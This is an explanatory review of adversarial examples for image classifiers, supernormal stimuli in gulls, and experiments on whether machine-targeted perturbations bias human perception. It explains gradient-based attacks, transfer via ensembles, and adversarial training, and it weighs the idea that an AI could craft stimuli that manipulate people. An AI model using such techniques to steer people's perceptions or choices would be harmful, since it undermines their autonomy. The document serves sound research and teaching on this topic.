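# Human susceptibility to adversarial-style stimuli and the possibility of AI-generated super-stimuli

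## What are adversarial examples and super-stimuli?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered by computation to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The change is usually so small that a person would still name the same object. Computer scientists described adversarial examples in image-recognising networks in 2013. A super-stimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial object or signal that draws a stronger response than the natural thing for which the response evolved or was learned. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, were already building super-stimuli out of cardboard and paint in the 1940s.

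Adversarial examples and super-stimuli now appear together in arguments about artificial intelligence. The reasoning is that if a computed change too faint to notice can mislead a machine, and a painted stick can excite a gull chick more than a likeness of its parent does, then an AI system might be able to compute pictures, sounds or text that affect people as strongly. Whether this follows depends on what each kind of stimulus does, and their effects are rather different.

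### How a small change moves a classifier

To an image classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats the process through many layers. At the end it has one score for each class it can name, such as cat, dog or ostrich. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. When there are only two classes, only the gap between the scores matters. If the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by *s*, then

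P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The network learns its weights in training. Engineers show it labelled images, measure its error with a quantity called the loss (commonly minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label), and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They get that direction from the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead, using the gradient with respect to the pixels.

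Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the discovery and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a label of their own choosing, and produced photographs of assorted objects that the network labelled "ostrich". Much later work turns the problem round: it fixes how large the change may be and asks how far the answer will move. With *x* for the image and *d* for the change, the attacker's problem is to

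maximise P(target class | x + d) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here *d* is the adversarial perturbation, the target class is the category the attacker wants to push the answer toward, and *ε* (epsilon) is the perturbation size, the limit on how large *d* can be. An attacker who does not care which wrong answer results can drop the target and lower the probability of the correct label.

A toy example with invented numbers shows one step of the search. Suppose an image has three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier computes the gap between "dog" and "cat" as s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 3.4.

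| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weight toward "dog" | +4 | −6 | +2 |
| Gradient of log P(dog) | +2.92 | −4.39 | +1.46 |
| Step, with ε = 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| New value | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

For the original image, s is −1.0, so P(dog) is 27 percent. The gradient shows that brightening pixels 1 and 3 and darkening pixel 2 will raise P(dog). The attacker moves each pixel by the full 0.05 in that direction, which raises s to −0.4 and P(dog) to 40 percent. Brightening all three pixels by 0.05 would be an equally large change, but its effects would cancel (4 − 6 + 2 = 0) and P(dog) would stay at 27 percent. The two changes differ only in direction, and the attacker uses the gradient to find the direction that works. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers usually take many small steps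 and recompute the gradient after each.

The limit in this example applies to the largest change in any single pixel, called the L-infinity norm of the change. Another common choice is to limit the L2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The step in the table has an L2 length of 0.087. An attacker limited to that L2 length would distribute the change unevenly, moving pixel 2 by 0.069 and pixel 3 by only 0.023, and would reach 41 percent. An epsilon therefore means little without its norm and scale. On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels.

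The three-pixel image needs a fairly large change at each pixel, but a real image needs only a tiny one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple reason. In a linear model with *n* pixel values and weights of average magnitude *m*, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by ε × m × n. Because *n* runs into the hundreds of thousands for a real image, tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. If the toy classifier had 150,000 pixel values instead of three, with an average weight a thousandth as large and a pixel change a tenth as large, the score would rise by 3 instead of 0.6, and P(dog) would go from 27 to 88 percent.

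Goodfellow and his co-authors derived a one-step attack from this, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". Their explanation of adversarial examples assumes that the network behaves linearly near the image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks along the attack direction and found that their output there is made up of many separate linear pieces.

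Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the change to the input must be invisible to people, and this matters when the subjects are human. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake although it looks to a human like a valid input. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object to including human perception in the definition. It would rule out adversarial examples for people, because anything that changed a person's answer would have changed what the person sees. They instead count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image. That seems the better choice here, though it assumes that a small perturbation does not change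 the image's true class.

### Transfer and adversarial training

Computing the gradient in the toy case required the classifier's weights. An attack is called white-box when the attacker has the weights and knows the network's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

Black-box attacks are feasible largely because of transfer, which means that a perturbation computed on one system also affects another. Szegedy and his co-authors found that images made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training images. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on their own network and try it on the closed one. This works better when the attacker targets several models at once, called an ensemble, because the perturbation then has to rely on something the models share. In work that Elsayed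 and colleagues cite, an image that fooled five models was more likely to fool a sixth that wasn't used to make it. Elsayed and colleagues used an ensemble of ten models.

Nobody can read a human brain's weights or compute its gradients, so someone designing a stimulus to shift a person's answer has two options. They can learn from people's recorded responses, or they can use the gradients of a neural network, called a guide model, and hope that what shifts the model's answer also shifts the person's. Experiments since 2018 suggest that this transfer works to some extent.

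Engineers can make a network more resistant to attacks by training it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a version in which half of the training loss came from ordinary images and half from the same images after a fast-gradient-sign attack, continually recomputed against the network's current weights. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a large epsilon of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, at which people still read the digits easily. Without this adversarial training, the network misread 89.4 percent of the attacked digits but only about 1 percent of clean ones. Adversarial training reduced the error on attacked digits to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped (the error stayed between 86 and 91 percent) because random changes mostly cancel, as in the toy example.

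The trained network still misclassified some attacked digits, with an average confidence of 81.4 percent. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that early adversarial training turned out to rely partly on gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network less vulnerable, and that other attacks then got around it. So a robustified network, one trained on adversarial perturbations so that small ones no longer change its answer, is robust only to some kinds of change and only up to some size.

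### Tinbergen's gulls

The idea of super-stimuli came from a different line of research, on what exactly animals respond to in their surroundings. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. Male sticklebacks attacked crude dummies with red bellies much harder than realistic ones without red. Robins attacked a bare tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

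The best-known case is the herring gull chick. The adult has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip, and the chick pecks at the patch until the parent brings up food. In 1930s experiments that Tinbergen describes, the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one with the patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. This makes red a sign stimulus, but the test didn't demonstrate a super-stimulus, because the altered bill drew fewer pecks than the natural one.

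In a 1950 study, Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck varied the dummies one feature at a time and counted pecks. A long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip drew the strongest response, though it hardly resembles a gull. The Peninsula Clarion, an Alaskan newspaper, puts the gain at 26 percent, but that figure is second-hand, and Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested the result statistically. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate, reports ten Cate's finding that Tinbergen's later accounts of the earlier patch experiments drifted away from the original data.

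A later and better-documented test used the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, hatched eggs in an incubator, so that the chicks had never seen a parent, and showed each chick a series of models for 30 seconds each. In a trial with 31 chicks, the ringed rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks, 27 percent more than the 17.1 drawn by a flat card model of an adult's head. In another trial, with 22 chicks, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the card head (20.9 against 10.4). In a third, it drew 22.0 against 20.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ross-Smith suspects that the other models in the third trial, most of which had several of the rod's features, made the chicks peck more in general.

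She also tested the rod's features separately. Adding three white stripes to the ordinary card head raised the count from 10.4 to 17.1, while making the bill longer or thinner made almost no difference. Exaggeration helped only up to a point. Chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick, and less at both 1 millimetre and 12.

Researchers have not settled why chicks prefer such an object. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the reason was that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where it looks long and narrow, but a model of the bill's underside did no better than the ordinary head. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that chicks prefer thin, red, ringed objects because they look like worms, but could not rule out that the preference is only a by-product of the chick's nervous system. Learning can produce a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift.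 An animal trained to respond to one colour and not to a neighbouring one may respond most strongly to a colour beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

An adversarial perturbation, such as the one added to the panda image, is small and changes the answer, whereas a super-stimulus can differ from the natural object by any amount and strengthens a response the animal already has. In the earlier notation, the designer of a super-stimulus drops the limit ε, replaces the probability of a target class with the strength of a response, and maximises that strength over all possible stimuli. Tinbergen searched by hand, with scissors and paint. A computer can search by gradient if it has an encoding model, which predicts how neurons or brain regions will respond to a given stimulus. The two traditions then share a method, but success at one task does not prove success at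 the other.

### Three claims to keep apart

Talk of stimuli that "hack" people tends to run together claims of very different strength.

The weakest is that a stimulus can bias a judgement slightly. Suppose that people see two copies of a photograph of a vase, one of them perturbed toward "cat", and must say which looks more like a cat. This is called a forced choice because participants have to pick one of the offered answers, even if they have no confidence in either. If they pick the perturbed copy 55 times in 100 where chance would give 50, and enough people take part to rule out luck, the perturbation has an effect, even though every participant may still see a vase.

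The claim that a stimulus can determine what people perceive is much stronger. It means that people who have time to look and can name whatever they see will report a cat. Evidence for it would have to come from a different task, with free answers and longer viewing, because forced choices at 55 percent cannot establish it, however many are collected.

Most of the worry about AI rests on the claim that a stimulus can override a person's interests by getting them to keep doing something that involves some loss to them and that they would reject on reflection. This can happen without any error of perception, since someone can see a thing exactly as it is and still be unable to leave it alone. Supporting the claim requires evidence about what people lose, what alternatives they have, and what they do once they understand what is happening to them. The gull experiments do not provide such evidence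 even for gulls. Some of Ross-Smith's rods were painted knitting needles, and no one measured whether a chick lost anything by pecking at one for half a minute.

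## Do perturbations made to fool machines also sway people?

Perturbations made to fool machines do sway people, but only slightly. In the two main studies, people gave the answer a perturbation favoured a few percentage points more often than they otherwise would have, and they usually still recognised the object in the photograph when they had time to look. Elsayed and colleagues published the first study in 2018. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presented that study's data again as its Experiment 1 and added experiments with much smaller perturbations and no time limit. All seven people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, so it extends the earlier work but isn't an independent confirmation.

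### Brief glimpses at a large perturbation

Elsayed and colleagues attacked an ensemble of ten convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. All ten were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Many of those categories are too narrow for most people ("Chesapeake Bay retriever"), so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar ones and paired these as cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. They also removed pictures that people could sort by overall colour. For example, they removed pets on green lawns because nearly all of them were dogs.

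Elsayed and colleagues placed a simulated retina in front of each network. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a finely detailed perturbation near the edge of a picture might fool a network without ever reaching the brain. The added layer converts each point's distance from the centre into a visual angle and blurs away detail too fine to see at that angle, based on measurements of macaque vision. Because the gradient passes back through the blur, the attack favours changes that an eye could detect. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that this step was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues later did not detect a reliable gain from it.

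The attack repeated the fast gradient sign method, changing pixel values by 2 levels at a time on the 0-to-255 scale, up to a limit of 32 levels from the original. That limit is an eighth of the brightness range, and people could see the perturbation on the screen. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks, then tested them on two networks outside the ensemble. The accuracy of those two networks fell from at least 96 percent on clean images to 17 percent or less, even though one had gone through adversarial training.

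Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people from their institute who were not involved in the project. Each participant sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross. A picture replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten random high-contrast patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. To prevent mix-ups, the researchers labelled the buttons and ran slower practice trials first. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

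The experiment rushed people for two reasons. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a small influence can show up as a change in the error rate. A short exposure also leaves less time for later stages of vision to send feedback to earlier ones. The networks in the ensemble have no such feedback, so people under time pressure may process images more like the networks do.

People made more mistakes on perturbed images than on clean ones, but almost any visible noise might have that effect. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore added a control in which they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and texture but destroys its alignment with the object. The two outside networks still classified 85 to 95 percent of the flipped versions correctly. People made more errors when the perturbation was upright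 than when it was flipped, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). Most participants did more than one of the three pairings, which gives 91 results in all, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbation pushes people toward a particular answer. When the only choices are "cat" and "dog", people may mistake a cat for a dog because the cat is harder to see or because it looks more like a dog. To separate these explanations, the researchers took pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed them toward "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger epsilon of 40, and offered only those two answers. Making the aeroplane harder to see would not favour either answer. People chose the target class more than half the time in all three pairings, with the strongest effect for spiders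 and snakes and the weakest for vegetables. The bias was significant only in fast answers.

This seems to be the best evidence in the 2018 paper. Veerabadran and colleagues list the lack of such a test as a weakness of Experiment 1, but they describe only the experiment's comparison of upright and flipped perturbations.

Their other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that a perturbation of this size may cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped control does not. To test this, they gave about 50 people the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the upright perturbation and 8.9 percent with the control. People with unlimited time should recognise a cat if they can see its features, so the remaining gap suggests that some of the original effect came from obscured features.

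That result also qualifies an earlier claim, made in the slides for a September 2018 talk on *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), that the effect mostly vanishes when people can look for longer. The evidence there was a single picture of a spider. Four of six people called the perturbed version a snake after a brief glimpse, and none of 13 did with more time. The later test, which used many images and a proper control, is better evidence. It points to a small effect that persists without the time limit, though this may be partly because the perturbation obscured the image.

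### Two copies of one picture

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations and removed the time pressure. They showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side until the participant answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The perturbation size, epsilon, was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. An epsilon of 2 is less than 1 percent of the brightness range.

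The researchers generated the perturbations using an ensemble of six ImageNet networks. Because participants worked at home, on screens of different sizes and at different distances, the researchers randomly rotated the image by up to 30 degrees, shrank it by up to half and shifted it at each step of the attack. This favoured perturbations that worked across many views. Every participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight catch trials with an obvious answer, such as a clean dog beside a clean cat. If a participant failed one catch trial (two in Experiment 4), the session ended and the researchers discarded the data.

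The table uses "cat" as the example. Each experiment had four conditions with different categories and about 100 people in each.

| Experiment | Original photograph | One copy | Other copy | People | Choices in the predicted direction, all sizes together (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed toward "cat" | Perturbed away from "cat" | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Not a cat | Perturbed toward "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
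| 4 | Neither a cat nor a truck | Perturbed toward "cat" | Perturbed toward "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since both pictures are of a cat. But raising a network's confidence in "cat" might sharpen the picture, and lowering it might blur the picture. Someone who picked the sharper copy would then agree with the network without responding to anything specific to cats.

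Experiment 3 deals with this by giving both copies the same perturbation, mirrored in one of them, so the two perturbations have the same size and texture. Mirroring left to right is also a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But mirroring does not equalise how visible the perturbation is in the finished picture. A pattern that follows the edges of an object can look quite different when it lies across them, so people might have been choosing the more distorted copy. In a separate control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the correctly aligned copies did look more distorted, but that distortion did not account for people's choices.

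Experiment 4 controls for a general preference for one copy over the other. Both copies carry an adversarial perturbation, one toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People choose the more cat-like copy in one block of trials and the more truck-like copy in the next. Someone who always picks the sharper or less distorted copy agrees with the network on one question and disagrees on the other, so they score 50 percent overall. Only a preference that changes with the question can raise the score above 50 percent. ImageNet has 120 kinds of dog but only 7 kinds of bottle, so when the researchers paired those two targets, they used an equal number of kinds from each to avoid giving either an unfair advantage.

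The weakness of Experiment 4 is that its question is close to nonsense. People asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat may interpret the question differently. That should mostly add noise, which is more likely to hide an effect than create one. It is more worrying that the instructions told participants that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. Some participants may have tried to guess what a machine would pick, and they could have guessed correctly without seeing anything catlike in the image.

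### Why a forced choice finds what naming hides

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for general readers, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Neither copy of a vase looks anything like a cat, so it is not obvious how the answers can contain any information.

A standard model of such judgements makes this less mysterious. Suppose that each copy gives the viewer some faint internal sense of how cat-like it is, and that this sense fluctuates at random from moment to moment. Write Δ for the average difference between the two copies and σ for the typical size of the random fluctuation in that difference. If people pick whichever copy seems more cat-like at that moment, then

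P(predicted copy) = Φ(Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The vase does not appear in this formula. Both copies contain the same vase, so it cancels when the viewer compares them. Under this model, choosing the predicted copy on 52 percent of trials corresponds to a Δ of just 0.05σ.

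When people name a single picture, they instead compare the evidence for "vase" with the evidence for "cat". If "vase" leads by 5σ, an invented but modest figure for a clear photograph, the chance of answering "cat" is about 3 in ten million. A perturbation that narrows the lead by 0.05σ raises that chance to about 4 in ten million, a change no experiment could detect. Brief exposure and masking, as in Experiment 1, make the effect easier to detect by reducing the lead. If the lead drops to 1σ, people answer wrongly 16 percent of the time, and the same perturbation raises that to 17 percent.

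Forcing people to choose also makes a lucky guess indistinguishable from real recognition, which is why the image-naming test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten possible answers. In the paired task, guessing cannot produce a bias by itself, since blind guesses fall equally on both copies. But the average doesn't show how the bias arises. A score of 52 percent could mean that everyone feels a tiny pull on every trial, or that the perturbation decides 4 trials in 100 and people guess on the other 96. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for one version of the second possibility, in which a few unusually effective pictures produce all of the bias. In Experiment 4, the bias per picture roughly followed a bell curve in almost all conditions, without the handful of outliers that this explanation requires.

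### How large is the effect?

At an epsilon of 2, people in Experiment 4 chose in the predicted direction on 52 percent of trials, 2 points above chance. For a network that was not used to make the perturbations, outputs matched the predicted direction on 85.3 percent of trials, about 35 points above chance.

The study was large enough to measure a shift of two percentage points. Its 389 participants made about 37,000 judgements. If these were split equally among the four perturbation sizes, about 9,300 were at epsilon 2, and random guessing would typically move the overall score by about half a point in either direction. The observed shift is about four times that. The effect on any one person is small, with a Cohen's d (here, the average shift divided by the spread between people) of 0.18. Experiments 2 and 3 gave almost the same value at this epsilon (0.18 and 0.20), and all three results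 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

Inattention explains little of the gap between people and machines. If participants had answered one trial in ten without looking, their score on the remaining trials would still be only 52.2 percent.

The effect grew with epsilon in all three experiments. In the table, the Experiment 4 score averaged between 55 and 57 percent over all four sizes. If the sizes count equally and the smallest gave 52 percent, the other three averaged roughly 56 to 59. Perturbations two to eight times as large therefore added several points, but people were still affected far less than the network was at the smallest size. The effect was also stronger for some categories than for others, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it rose more steeply with epsilon for some categories. Still, people scored reliably above chance in each of the twelve conditions taken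 separately.

Pictures that had a larger effect on the separate network also tended to have a larger effect on people, but only weakly. The correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 for Experiments 2, 3 and 4, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. An attacker who used the network's response to pick the pictures most likely to work on people would therefore do only slightly better than chance. The researchers found no sign that conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture painted onto empty sky, worked better than inconspicuous ones. When they shuffled the data to check their statistics, the effects disappeared.

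In a separate test that showed one perturbed picture at a time, participants still made relatively few errors in naming the object, even at epsilon 16. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) likewise found that people's category judgements are highly stable under small perturbations generated with standard networks, although perturbations generated with robustified networks had much larger effects.

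The samples limit how widely the numbers apply, because all the participants were in North America and the researchers did not collect their age or sex. Experiments 2 to 4 also do not show which property of a perturbation people respond to. A fifth experiment provides some evidence on this by comparing perturbations from two kinds of network.

### Does the brain register the perturbation?

If a perturbation sways choices that feel arbitrary, it should leave some trace in the brain. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) looked for one with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

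Fourteen people lay in a scanner and viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. They saw each picture in four versions: one clean, two with white-box perturbations that made VGG19, a standard image network, classify the picture as a gibbon, and one with random Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues call the noise a black-box attack because it wasn't designed against a particular network, which is a looser use of the term than usual.

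Brain activity and network activity have no common units, so the researchers compared them indirectly. For each brain region, they calculated how dissimilar the activity patterns were for every pair of pictures and put the results in a 48-by-48 table. They built the same kind of table for each part of the network. A brain table and a network table are similar when the same pairs of pictures produce similar activity in both, and the same pairs produce different activity in both.

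In several visual areas, including the earliest stage of visual cortex, the brain's table for white-box images showed a small but statistically significant resemblance to the network's table for clean images. The brain's tables for clean images and for Gaussian noise showed no such resemblance. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently from random noise, and that a later stage of the visual system may correct for it. Veerabadran and colleagues cite this difference as a necessary condition for any effect on behaviour. That is fair, because a perturbation that the brain treated exactly like random noise could not push people toward a chosen answer.

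The evidence is thin, though. The brain's response to clean pictures did not reliably match the network's, although one would expect that match to be the strongest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the low signal-to-noise ratio of fMRI made some of their comparisons hard to interpret. They also showed each version of the pictures in separate scanning runs, so differences between runs could be mistaken for differences between kinds of noise, and they matched the strength of the Gaussian noise to the other perturbations by eye.

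While in the scanner, participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad class, living or non-living, as the one before. Accuracy was 97.5 percent for clean pictures, 97.7 and 96.6 percent for the two white-box attacks, and 99.2 percent for Gaussian noise. These differences were not significant, and response times did not differ either. Han and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial examples cannot affect perceptual experience goes too far. The pictures stayed up for 300 milliseconds with no mask, the question was easy, and nearly every answer was correct. Participants could answer by recognizing the object, so a perturbation that shifts choices by two percentage points in a close comparison would not show up in the accuracy figures.

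### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4, successful or failed, seems to have come out between 2024 and 2026. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, January 2024) changed image credits for one figure and added missing references.

The closest thing to a replication is in the original paper, by the same team using the same methods. Veerabadran and colleagues reran Experiment 4 with perturbations from two other sets of networks. About 380 people again chose in the predicted direction, on 51.5 percent of trials with one set and 52.5 percent with the other. The team also found that some image pairs had an effect in separate groups of participants, which suggests that the effect comes partly from the images and does not depend on a few suggestible people.

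*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), a later study by other researchers, used about 20,000 generated images of handwritten-style digits, chosen because neural networks were uncertain about them or disagreed with one another. The researchers asked 400 people which number they saw, excluded 154 for failing attention checks, and analysed nearly 117,000 answers from the rest. Because the images were ambiguous from the start, the results concern how people differ in reading unclear pictures, not whether a small perturbation can change how they read a clear one.

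In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 64 people had to sort 1,008 images into one of two categories, with no time limit, and rate their confidence. The researchers again used models to generate the images, this time from the two categories on offer, and participants judged one image at a time. Neither study tests whether two nearly identical copies of an ordinary photograph can bias people toward different answers.

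A direct test would be inexpensive. If the true effect at epsilon 2 is as large as the published one, a new team using the same number of trials per person would need about 240 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. The original team recruited participants online, paid them $8 to $15 an hour, and published their responses.

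## If people can guess a machine's wrong label, have they been fooled?

In the experiments described so far, people judged pictures for themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead asked people to predict a machine's judgement. They told participants that the machine names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then showed them pictures that had led to such answers and asked them to guess each one. Participants did better than chance in all eight experiments. Researchers disagree about whether this means the images affect people as they affect machines, or only that people are good at guessing.

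### Thinking like a machine

The first five experiments used fooling images, which are patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. These images don't have to stay close to a photograph, so there is no limit ε. In most of these experiments, the images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies patterns and keeps the ones that raise a network's confidence. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled one golden blob "bagel". The last three experiments used altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture.

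Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, which had 400. They mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. The mean agreement in the table comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data.

| Experiment | Images | Answer options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
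|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Same 48 | All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 8 images like television static | Pick the image that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
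| 5 | 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In Experiment 1, people might have chosen "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob merely because bagels are golden. In Experiment 2, Zhou and Firestone therefore offered the machine's second choice as the alternative, which for this image was "pretzel". People still preferred the machine's first choice, though less strongly.

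### How much agreement is 90 percent?

The figures of about 90 percent for Experiments 3a and 3b are the share of participants who agreed with the machine under a lenient rule. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 percent of people guessing at random would pass by this rule. None of the 335 actual participants matched the machine on half or more of the images, and the average was fewer than five matches. The figures are good evidence that people beat chance, but they don't measure by how much.

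Agreement also varied widely from image to image. A few images looked like the object the machine named, such as a chain-link fence. Others had a feature that suited the machine's label but also several other labels, such as the repeating rectangles in the image labelled "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the most popular choice differed from the machine's on at least three-quarters of the images. The machine's label ranked ninth or tenth on average, still much higher than a random label would.

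Dujmović and colleagues explain this pattern by educated guessing, in which people use colour or shape to rule out some labels and then guess among the rest. A rough calculation shows that the same modest ability could produce both 10 percent and 74 percent agreement. Suppose that people can narrow the 48 labels to six, including the machine's, for 54 percent of the images, and that they guess blindly on the others. With all 48 labels on offer, they would match the machine on 0.54 × 1/6 + 0.46 × 1/48, or 10 percent of images. With only the machine's label and one random alternative on offer, the alternative would be among the six about one time in nine, so they would match on roughly 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 74 percent. Both results agree with the table, but two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two results, so this does not prove that people guessed in this way.

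When *eLife* reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the reviewers asked whether the reanalysis supported Zhou and Firestone's more modest conclusion, that people can anticipate machine errors better than most had supposed. The reanalysis does support this conclusion, since agreement remained above chance. But it does not support the original paper's stronger claim that agreement in Experiment 1 was surprisingly universal.

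### Changing the answer options

If people are guessing from visible features, their success should depend on the other labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 fooling images, each of which AlexNet had given one of 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence. The 200 participants saw four labels for each image. Half saw AlexNet's label among three random ones, and the other half saw it among three that also fitted the image's obvious features. For example, AlexNet labelled an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with AlexNet 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they were competing, where blind guessing would give 25 percent.

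The remaining 3.5 points were statistically significant but hard to interpret. The researchers chose the competing labels by their own judgement. If some of those labels fitted the image poorly, people would pick the machine's label more than a quarter of the time even if they had no particular tendency to agree with the machine.

Another experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had classified alike, which might seem to make them more likely to fool people too. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were competing labels. The second result is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen the competing labels with the help of names that 20 other people had given the images. Still, it shows that people saw something in these images, and that it usually wasn't what the networks'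 label described.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The algorithm's inventors had made five fooling images for each category, such as "penguin", and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like that category. New participants chose the machine's label well above chance for the "most like" images and below chance for the "least like" images, although the network's confidence was equal for both.

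Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that careful selection of images and labels can lower agreement as well as raise it, so they tested images made in other ways. Agreement was at chance for patterns evolved pixel by pixel to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. They also used gradients to alter random pixels until a network trained on ImageNet assigned a label with more than 99 percent confidence. Participants who had to say which of three such images matched a given category did no better than chance, and no single image drew significantly more agreement than guessing would produce.

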